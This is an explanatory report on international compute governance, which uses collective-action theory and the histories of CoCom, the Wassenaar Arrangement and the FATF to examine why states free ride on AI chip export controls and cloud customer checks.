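# Collective action and participation in international compute governance

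## What compute governance is, and why each participant is tempted to stay out

Compute governance is policy that influences artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing power, or "compute", that AI systems need. Most compute comes from specialised chips called AI accelerators, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres.

Compute is easier for governments to control than data, algorithms or researchers, because files and ideas cross borders more easily than racks of chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the properties that make hardware convenient to regulate: inspectors can detect it, sellers can withhold it, officials can count it, and only a few companies supply it. But those companies are based in several countries, and the data centres are spread across many more. If one government adopts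 strict rules alone, some business moves abroad. Common rules require each government to give something up, and each does best when the others carry the burden. Economists use the term free riding for benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself.

### From chip design to rented computing power

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factory. Its engineers design the circuits with specialised software and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon discs with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that use it. Three other firms make the high-bandwidth memory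 that supplies the processor with data, and a further step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one working part.

Some buyers of finished chips use them in-house, while others rent them out. *Cloud Computing and International Security* (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024) describes how a cloud provider pays for the buildings, chips, power and cooling and charges users for what they consume over the internet. The most basic service, called "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) in American rules, gives customers bare virtual machines and storage on which to run any software. AI developers often rent because a large data centre costs so much to build.

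Every data centre is also located in a host state, which can inspect the site, tax it or cut off its power. The home government of the company that runs it may have a claim too. Heim and colleagues cite the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after the government had trouble getting data that American providers stored abroad.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard antitrust measure, to show how concentrated each stage is. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

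| Stage | Who holds it | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | 74% together | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | no figure |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | Plants in Taiwan | 92% | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
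| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 1,410 |

Some of these figures are rough. Akimitsu cites research from 2021 for Taiwan's share, and the cloud row uses revenue as a stand-in for installed chips. Nvidia's share may also not last, because the large cloud companies have begun to design their own accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with Alibaba and Huawei in China. Still, it is clear enough that chipmaking is far more concentrated than the fairly open business of renting out compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. A rule about chipmaking therefore needs the consent of only a few governments, while a rule about cloud customers needs the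 consent of every state where a large data centre could be located.

### The legal tools

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. For AI chips, whether an exporter needs a licence depends mostly on the chip's capabilities and destination.

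BIS measures a chip's capability by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Without the second factor, a designer could raise the score by using less precise arithmetic. BIS set one main threshold at 4,800 in its October 2023 rules. TPP measures only raw calculation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that memory speed and the links between chips also limit what a large cluster can train, but they still prefer a count of operations as the trigger for regulation because it is simpler.

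BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. The October 2023 rules also apply to buyers elsewhere whose parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid them by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Because advanced foundries depend on American equipment and software, the rule covers much of the world's chip output. It can apply, for example, to a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes for a Chinese customer, which American law would ordinarily do little to restrict.

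Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require suppliers to establish who their customers are, keep records, and report or refuse some customers. Banks have long had such duties, and Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to take on similar ones for the few customers who train the largest models. The argument for adding KYC to export controls is that the controls leave two gaps. One is diversion, in which a buyer passes a controlled chip on to a person or use that the licence forbids. The other is remote access, in which a customer uses chips in someone else's data centre over a network without receiving any goods.

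### Why a shared interest is not enough

Even if every state with large data centres agreed that customer checks would make the world safer, it is possible that none would introduce them. The economist Mancur Olson gave the general reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A collective good is one that nobody in the group can be kept from enjoying once somebody provides it. Anyone who contributes to it gets only a fraction of the benefit, and so contributes too little or nothing. Olson concluded that members of a large group will not act on their common interest, even when they agree completely on the goal, unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing.

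Small groups do better at providing a collective good because one member may gain enough from it to provide it alone. The burden is then shared unequally, since the smaller members already have as much of the good as they would have bought themselves and contribute nothing more. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and thought it might explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

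### Ten host states

A small example shows how this plays out for data centres. Its numbers are invented.

Ten states can each require their cloud providers to check customers. A state that does so gives each of the ten, itself included, a safety benefit of 1. Complying costs it 1. It also loses business worth 2, because some customers avoid the checks by moving to states without them, which share that business equally.

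When k states have joined, each member gets a safety benefit of k but gives up 3, leaving k − 3. Each outsider gets the same benefit, gives up nothing, and gains a share of the displaced business, for a total of k + 2k/(10 − k). An outsider that joined would raise membership to k + 1 and get k − 2, so staying out is worth 2 + 2k/(10 − k) more than joining.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider would get by joining | Gain from staying out |
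|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 27 | 7 | 20 |
| 10 | 7 | – | – | – |

If all ten join, the business has nowhere to go and the example counts it as lost, which leaves each state with 7. If none joins, each has 0. Every state prefers the first outcome, but each does better by staying out, however many others have joined. Holding out can also become more lucrative as the regime grows. The gain from staying out rises from 2 at the start to 20 for the last holdout, because each new member adds to the displaced business and leaves one fewer state competing for it.

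Leakage is the movement of restricted business to suppliers or countries outside the rules. Olson's book explains why it does so much damage. Some collective goods are "inclusive", meaning that one more person can enjoy them without taking anything from the rest, so a group that provides them can tolerate a few free riders. Others are "exclusive", like the high price that a cartel maintains by restricting output. The total benefit is fixed, so members lose whatever an outsider takes, and a single firm outside the cartel can ruin it. Customer checks involve both kinds of good, because the safety benefit is inclusive but members can lose data-centre business to outsiders, as a cartel's members can lose sales.

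The example overstates the damage a holdout can do. Olson noted that a holdout does less damage if its costs climb steeply as it expands, and a real host state cannot quickly absorb nine other countries' customers, because it needs chips and, above all, electricity to serve them. In the United States, according to Akimitsu, a typical new generator now waits about five years to connect to the grid.

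The example also understates the harm a holdout can do. The total over all ten states is higher with one holdout (81) than with none (70), because the displaced business continues in the holdout's data centres and does no harm there. Heim and colleagues expect instead that rules in one country alone would push malicious actors and high-risk projects towards places with less scrutiny. If the customers who move are the ones the checks were meant to catch, a regime of nine may deliver much less than nine tenths of the safety. Heim and colleagues also doubt that every state would see the benefit. Some may advertise light rules to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

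### Joining, complying, and how much to promise

No authority stands over states to enforce their agreements, as courts do within a country. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must be better off inside than outside without help from a third party. Threats can help make membership the better choice, but only if the other members would really carry them out.

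That condition limits the treaty's size. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models a treaty in which each contributing state pays c, and each contribution gives every contributor a benefit d. States first choose whether to sign, and the signatories then decide together whether to contribute. They do so only if their number exceeds c/d, and the treaty settles at the smallest whole number above c/d. For the ten host states, c is 3 (the cost of compliance plus the lost business) and d is 1, so the treaty stops at four members. Three would break even and have no reason to keep the checks. Four gain 1 each, and if any of them left, the other three would drop the checks and the leaver would lose its gain too. A fifth member would get 2 inside the treaty but about 5.3 outside, because the other four would keep the checks without it.

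Barrett argues that when an agreement has many members, states can't credibly threaten to drop the checks for good if anyone cheats, even though they deal with each other year after year. Carrying out the threat would hurt the states that made it. Once someone has cheated, all of them would do better to renegotiate and start again, and the cheat knows this.

Full cooperation among many states is possible mainly when it achieves little. In one of Barrett's examples, each state's contribution costs it 149 and gives every state a benefit of 1. As many as 150 states can sustain full cooperation, but each receives 150 at a cost of 149, a net gain of 1.

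States mostly keep their treaty promises, and looking only at that record makes it easy to miss the temptation to stay out. A group of scholars around the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded from the record that treaties need little enforcement, and that most breaches come from vague texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record but disputed the conclusion. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut its support for music, counts about as many mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, just as states tend to choose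 treaties they can keep.

One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a model of two states cutting tariffs, the gain from cheating grows faster with depth than the gain from cooperating. Sustaining a 5 percent cut takes the threat of only two periods of punishment, but even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

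A treaty can therefore have high participation and compliance but little depth. For example, all ten host states could join and fully comply with a treaty that requires cloud providers to record who pays the bill, but nothing would change because providers already do this. Barrett calls an agreement that everyone joins a consensus treaty, and argues that states still free ride within it by promising too little. On the dispute between Chayes and Chayes and their critics, he holds that compliance was never the binding constraint. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave like a non-member, so a threat strong enough to keep states from leaving is also strong enough to make them comply. The hard part is getting states to join a treaty that places any burden on them.

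### What a chokepoint changes

The supply chain suggests that some host states matter more than others, although the argument so far has assumed they matter equally. Lithography and packaging are both chokepoints, meaning stages with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the rest of the chain.

The power of a chokepoint has little to do with price. Akimitsu uses the standard result that when an input becomes more expensive, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to that input's share of the total. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds about 1 percent. But without the input, the product can't be made at all. Chokepoints can also work against the United States. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply of gallium, a metal that goes into some chips in tiny amounts. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and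 banned sales to the United States in 2024.

A chokepoint helps compute governance in two ways. It shrinks the group that has to agree, perhaps to one company and the government that licenses it, so Olson's small-group logic applies. It also provides a way to discipline everyone else. Suppose the supplier of advanced chips sold only to host states that check customers, and that an outsider lost 5, in the units of the example, by going without the chips. States would then gain by joining until six were in, and the seventh would be indifferent. A loss of more than 20 would bring in all ten. In practice the sanction would be stronger, since a holdout without chips has nothing to rent to customers who leave the member states. Heim and colleagues suggest an arrangement of this sort, a club whose members get a benefit that outsiders can be denied. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used restrictions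 on trade with non-members in a similar way.

The supplier loses sales by doing this, however, and may stop. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Buyers will also look for substitutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chipmaking may not stay concentrated, and urges governments to develop the tools that take longest, such as meters and licences built into the chips, while it still is.

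### Denying others and restraining oneself

Governments use compute governance for two different purposes. One is joint denial, in which several suppliers agree to keep chips, or the machines that make them, from a third party. Only the suppliers have to agree, but each of them can profit by selling what the others hold back, which is Olson's cartel problem. Having few suppliers makes cooperation much easier, and so does the visibility of exports at the border, at least until someone diverts the goods or rents out the chips remotely.

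The other job is mutual restraint, in which rivals agree to limit what they do themselves, for example by capping the compute that anyone may use to train a model. A cartel of suppliers cannot simply impose such limits, because some of the states that control the supply would themselves have to hold back. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation. But the model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, and it is doubtful that the United States and China can see this about each other. Heim and colleagues count cooperation between the two as a key challenge, because AI has both military and civilian uses and both governments want to lead.

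Proposals for mutual restraint therefore focus heavily on inspection. Al Ramiah and colleagues design a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide ability to stop training runs above a set size, using chip registries, know-your-customer (KYC) checks, export controls and limits inside the hardware. They do not assume the political will exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that any monitoring device on the chips would have to survive attack by a state.

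The two jobs share many tools, but it is disputed whether they help or hinder each other. *The Closing Window* sees export controls on chipmaking machines as preparation for later restraint, because they limit the number of factories inspectors would have to watch. It would allow exports of the machines only to countries likely to accept inspection. Yet a country cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own factories, and if it succeeds, chipmaking will no longer be concentrated in a few places. Assessments of China's progress differ. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one that puts Chinese chipmaking generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography, and another that finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

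## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: export controls agreed among allies

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a precedent for governments that want to keep chips from a rival. Through it, the United States and its allies jointly withheld advanced goods from the Soviet Union, China and their partners for most of the Cold War. CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994, even though its members were tempted to undercut one another.

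### An informal committee with a veto

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concludes that the members probably never signed anything. They relied on a gentlemen's agreement that created no legal duties, and a firm that broke the rules could be punished only under a member's national law.

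CoCom's informality made it easier for governments to take part. A treaty would have gone to national parliaments, where ministers would have had to defend the embargo in public. West German officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because other members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly.

CoCom members kept three lists of controlled goods. The lists of munitions and nuclear equipment caused little argument. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses (dual-use goods), such as computers and jet engines. Its strictest part named goods that members would not sell to communist countries without special permission. For other goods, the committee set a maximum quantity or only asked the seller's government to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale.

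A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which put each request to a weekly CoCom meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could veto another's export. Members approved most requests. Of the 1,087 they considered in 1977, they approved 836 and refused 31, while the rest were withdrawn or still pending. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals. The low refusal rate may understate how strict the controls were, since firms had little reason to apply when they expected a veto.

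A government could also override a refusal by invoking its national interest. A State Department official told the OTA that this happened only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee. Britain, for example, first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments.

### Why members resisted, and why they stayed

The allies gave up more trade than the United States did, and they were less convinced that the trade was dangerous. Michael Mastanduno's *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990) describes East-West trade as one of the most divisive issues in the Atlantic alliance, with American officials generally wanting broader restrictions than Western European governments did. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the OTA that if their companies could not sell a product to the Soviet Union, it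 would buy an equivalent elsewhere.

They also suspected that the controls served American companies. The committee was supposed to decide a request within 18 days, but the United States often took much longer. American law also required a French company to get a new American licence before reselling American goods abroad. Some French officials thought members vetoed a rival's sale until their own firms could make the same product. American exporters, who led the market in computers, filed about two in five of the requests in 1977. Members refused 70 requests from 1974 to 1976, none of them American, but this does not show favouritism, because the United States objected most often and was unlikely to veto its own requests. American executives, in turn, complained that European and Japanese firms were dodging the rules.

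Even so, no member left CoCom. All of them saw the Soviet Union as a military threat and would have restricted arms sales anyway. Membership also had private benefits. Japan could point to CoCom's list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell ships or aircraft of military value. Companies watched their foreign competitors for illegal sales, so governments could get information with little effort.

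American technology also tied allies to CoCom, since companies that relied on American parts needed Washington's goodwill. In the early years, American aid did too. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to stop aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, unless stopping it would harm American security. No president cut off aid under the act. According to the OTA, presidents could use CoCom's exceptions to justify waiving the penalty and so avoid a quarrel with an ally.

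The United States also asked less of its allies than of its own exporters. Its control list was always stricter than the one CoCom members shared, and it accepted repeated cuts to the shared list. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality. Both could supply some listed goods, but they usually avoided sales that would cause a serious confrontation.

All this limited how much CoCom changed. When the OTA asked officials in Europe and Japan whether things would be different without it, the general answer was "yes, but not much". Governments would have kept their own controls on weapons and relaxed those on dual-use goods. By Downs and his colleagues' measure, CoCom was therefore deepest on dual-use goods, where it was also most controversial.

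### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany forced its companies to cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and pushed the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

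Twenty years later, the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks had agreed to finance the project, and European manufacturers had contracts to equip it, using turbine technology from the American company General Electric. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made such equipment under American licences, including for contracts they had already signed.

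CoCom had never agreed to embargo this equipment, and European governments backed their companies. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid several firms from obeying the American order. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to deliver its compressors. The US Commerce Department retaliated by cutting off American supplies to firms that shipped equipment, but the deliveries continued. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982. He announced at the same time that the allies would study their energy and credit policies and tighten controls on strategic technology, but France denied being part of any such deal.

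Reagan had weakened his case in April 1981 by ending an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, which let American farmers keep their Soviet customers while European factories were supposed to give up theirs. Carrying out the threat was also expensive for American business. It punished the subsidiaries and licensees of American companies, and showed foreign manufacturers that Washington might cancel a contract because it involved American technology. This is an example of Barrett's problem of credibility, because the longer the United States enforced the penalty, the more it damaged its own companies and alliances.

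### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, 1987

A few years later, two companies broke a rule that their governments had accepted. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the control systems. Because CoCom embargoed machines of this precision, Toshiba Machine described the machines on its export application as a simpler model. The first ones arrived in the early 1980s.

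In late 1985, an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the sale reported it to CoCom. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied the allegation, and they did not pursue the matter until the United States produced more evidence. The sale became public in March 1987. American officials said that better propellers had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to detect. How much the machines contributed is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

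Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, for a sale worth about $17 million, and gave two of its managers suspended prison sentences. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Congress considered these penalties too weak. Its 1988 trade act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and stopped federal agencies from buying from Toshiba and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, with some exemptions.

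Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, lengthened the export bans it could impose, and hired more staff to check licences. Norway also tightened its law. At a meeting in January 1988, CoCom's members agreed to enforce the controls more strictly and to shorten the lists. Officials described this approach as building higher fences around fewer goods.

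The case exposed free riding in enforcement, which CoCom's voting rules could do little to prevent. A government that investigates its own exporters loses money and jobs and suffers embarrassment, while the whole alliance shares the security benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to accept a company's assurances, as Japan initially did.

### Coercion or persuasion

Scholars disagree about whether American pressure or shared interest did more to hold CoCom together. The OTA credits American pressure in the early years, citing the enormous economic leverage the United States had over Western Europe after the war. It relies partly on figures Gunnar Adler-Karlsson compiled for his book *Western Economic Warfare*. The table combines these figures with Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre's estimates of the length of the embargo list, which the OTA also reproduces. Sums are in billions of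 dollars.

| Year | American aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 265 (March), 170 (August) |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 | no figure |

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, explains the growth of CoCom's list better than American aid does. The list tripled between 1949 and 1951, while aid fell by more than half. After the war, in 1954, members cut the list by more than a third, although American aid still exceeded their total trade with Eastern Europe. By then, however, most of the aid was military, and the United States would have weakened its own defence by withdrawing it. The number of items is also a crude measure, because one entry can cover a single instrument or a whole class of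 machines.

Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), gives more weight to leadership than to threats. In his account, allies cooperated best when Washington persuaded them that the goods on the list mattered militarily, applied the same rules at home and ran the licensing system fairly. Cooperation suffered when the United States used trade controls to try to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole or to punish Soviet behaviour. The political scientist Lisa Martin, in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), argues that states often need pressure before they join sanctions, but that the pressure is credible only if the leading state accepts costs of its own. Reagan's decision on grain made American pressure less credible in 1982.

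The two crises fit a combination of these arguments. American threats failed in 1982, when the allies had never agreed to the restriction, but helped bring quick reforms in 1987, when Japan and Norway had accepted the rule and had failed to enforce it. Pressure was also easier in the Toshiba case because the American market mattered greatly to Toshiba, and because the sanctions targeted a few companies rather than challenging four European governments at once, as in 1982.

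### Wassenaar: common lists and national decisions

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Its 17 members wanted to give Russia access to advanced technology, and in November 1993 they began to negotiate a successor, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They dissolved CoCom in March 1994 but kept their national controls in place until the new body was ready. Russia joined the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, as a founding participant. The Arrangement now has 42 members, including Ukraine but not China, which applied unsuccessfully in the 2000s.

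The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), states that the arrangement targets no country or group of countries. Members agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list, and promise to control everything on them. But each government decides alone whether to grant a licence, so a member that refuses an export cannot stop another from allowing the same sale.

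For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member that approves an export another member refused within the previous three years must notify all members within 60 days, and preferably within 30. This helps members see who is undercutting whom, but only after the approval, and the text prescribes no penalty. France, Russia and Ukraine also stated that they regard the dual-use list as a reference for choosing what to control, which is a looser reading than the promise suggests.

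A CoCom member could veto a sale, whereas a Wassenaar member can veto only changes to the common rules. That difference became important after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Western governments wanted to restrict technology exports to Russia, which as a Wassenaar member could block new entries on the control list. Bromley and Maletta (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) write that members have since failed to adopt several major proposals. Agreement was often slow even without a Russian veto.

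Members of the arrangement still make some changes to its control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting. They also kept exchanging information about arms transfers. The next plenary meeting is due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year.

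### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Members have responded to the vetoes by adopting the blocked controls themselves. They could use proposals that experts had already discussed in Wassenaar, on subjects such as quantum computers, semiconductors and industrial 3D printing. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2026) reports that a growing number of states, as well as the European Union, adopted such controls in 2025.

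The United States gave other countries an incentive to match its controls. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) began to require a licence for exporting certain chipmaking, quantum and 3D-printing items anywhere in the world. It also created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries that control the same items in an equivalent way. Exporters can ship to and among these countries without applying for a licence, so the exception works as a small club whose members benefit from easier trade in the controlled goods.

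Eligibility depends on both the item and the country. The table shows how many countries, excluding the United States, were listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) when the exception began and three months later.

| Controlled item | Countries, 6 September 2024 | Countries, 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
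| Quantum computers | 7 | 14 |
| Certain machines for etching chips | 8 | 14 |
| Know-how for chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design | 7 | 13 |
| Masks for EUV lithography | 2 | 5 |
| Certain 3D-printing equipment | 2 | 5 |

Many of these governments had been negotiating similar controls before the exception existed, so the increase does not show that the exception persuaded anyone. Its benefit to close partners is also modest, mainly less paperwork and delay, because the bureau presumes approval of licences for a favoured group made up of most Wassenaar members. The December 2024 list included no country outside Wassenaar, and it left out South Korea, a member and a leading chipmaker.

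The European Commission says it cannot adopt most export controls for the whole EU on its own authority, because the member states belong to the international regimes and the Commission does not. Some countries therefore began to write their own lists, which differed in wording and coverage, while others had none. The law firm Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among those that controlled emerging technologies this way.

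Because national control lists differed, a company could move a product within the EU's single market from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that more than half the member states had controls beyond the common EU list, and that the Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork". EU law partly addresses this by allowing a member state to require licences for items on another's list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new compilation of these lists in July 2026.

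The Commission went further in September 2025, when it expanded the common EU list to include items that Russia had blocked, such as quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. It relied on member states' commitments, as members of Wassenaar, to control the additional items uniformly, according to its report on these powers (European Commission, 2026). The list took effect in November 2025, and Britain adopted largely matching controls the next month. A further update, in force since 20 November 2026, covers more equipment for EUV lithography and for depositing metals on chips, according to AEB's exporter guide *Check your material master* (2026).

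Smaller groups can act when the full membership cannot, but without a common decision, reluctant members face less pressure. In late 2024 American and allied officials were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Bromley and Maletta report that such alternatives have gained little support, and that the existing regimes keep functioning because members still value them.

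The United States, which did most to hold CoCom together, has become less involved. Bromley and Maletta cite reports that the Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments. The Trump administration has also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. Allies may be less willing to give up sales for a common purpose if they think Washington will trade away its own restrictions. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to align foreign controls on chipmaking machines with American ones, would need allies' cooperation, and some American observers think it would probably fail without renewed negotiations.

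## The Financial Action Task Force: how customer checks spread to the world's banks

CoCom left each government to police its own exporters, and governments that wanted to stop money laundering similarly had to rely on one another. Money laundering means passing criminal income through banks or businesses to make it look legitimate. If one country makes its banks check customers, launderers can move their deposits to a country that does not, whose banks then earn the fees. Yet most governments now require banks to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets these standards, has about forty members and no treaty. Lawfare's *Criminal Justice & the Rule of Law* describes it as a 65-person body based in Paris.

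### Recommendations, regional bodies and evaluations

The G7 governments founded FATF in 1989 to tackle the laundering of drug money. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists eight other founding countries, including the banking centres of Switzerland and Luxembourg. In forty recommendations, the members asked governments to make money laundering a crime, supervise their banks and require customer checks. They extended the recommendations to the proceeds of all serious crimes in 1996 and to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, according to *FATF*, a summary by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI.

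FATF's mandate is formally non-binding, according to the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate*. Members promise to follow the recommendations and to let others evaluate how well they do so. As with CoCom's gentlemen's agreement, governments do not have to get a treaty through parliament.

FATF stayed small and reached other countries through nine regional bodies, such as those for the Caribbean, West Africa and the Asia-Pacific. A country that joins one accepts the same recommendations and evaluations without becoming a member of FATF. Together, FATF and the regional bodies cover 205 jurisdictions, including territories such as the Cayman Islands.

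Each jurisdiction goes through a "mutual evaluation" roughly once a decade. Experts from other governments and international organisations first assess its "technical compliance", meaning whether its laws match the recommendations. They then visit the country to judge whether the laws work in practice. The government can dispute the draft report. FATF's members, or those of the regional body, then adopt and publish the final version. In the latest round, a country also receives a list of key actions to complete within three years.

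### From the blacklist of 2000 to the grey list

For its first decade FATF relied on peer pressure, and its members rejected a blacklist. But in 2000 it began to name "non-cooperative countries and territories" and threatened to limit their access to members' financial markets. It named 23 in 2000 and 2001, none of them a member at the time. Most of these jurisdictions passed new laws within two years, according to *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002). FATF removed the last of them, Myanmar, from the list in October 2006.

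The present listing system dates from 2010 and is based on evaluations, so FATF members can be listed too. FATF puts a country with serious weaknesses on the grey list if its government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and on the blacklist if the country does not cooperate or make enough progress. The blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks to all three, and to take countermeasures, such as restricting financial dealings, against Iran and North Korea.

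allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes a country that recently went through the whole process. FATF grey-listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024. The government tightened bank supervision, made it easier for officials to find out who owns a company, and increased prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and authorised a visit to check that the reforms were working and would last. It removed the country that October, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) counts 22 countries on the grey list after the June meeting. With four removed and none added in October, 18 remained.

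### Why foreign banks do the punishing

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that FATF expressly does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country.

Banks may still react because of how international payments work. A bank in Abidjan that wants to pay a supplier in dollars usually holds an account with a larger foreign bank, called its correspondent, which makes the payment. Regulators can fine the correspondent if it handles criminal money, and American rules require it to consider how well the other bank's home country supervises banks. When FATF lists that country, the correspondent may ask for more documents, delay payments or close the account. Closing the account is often cheapest because a small bank in a poor country brings in few fees.

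This partly avoids the credibility problem that Barrett describes, which weakened Reagan's pipeline sanctions, because a correspondent bank protects itself by dropping a risky client and no government has to vote for the penalty.

Governments have also cited the threat of economic harm from listing to weaken opposition to new laws, and businesses in some countries have used it to press their governments to comply, according to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024). For years, however, the evidence that listing caused such harm was mostly anecdotal.

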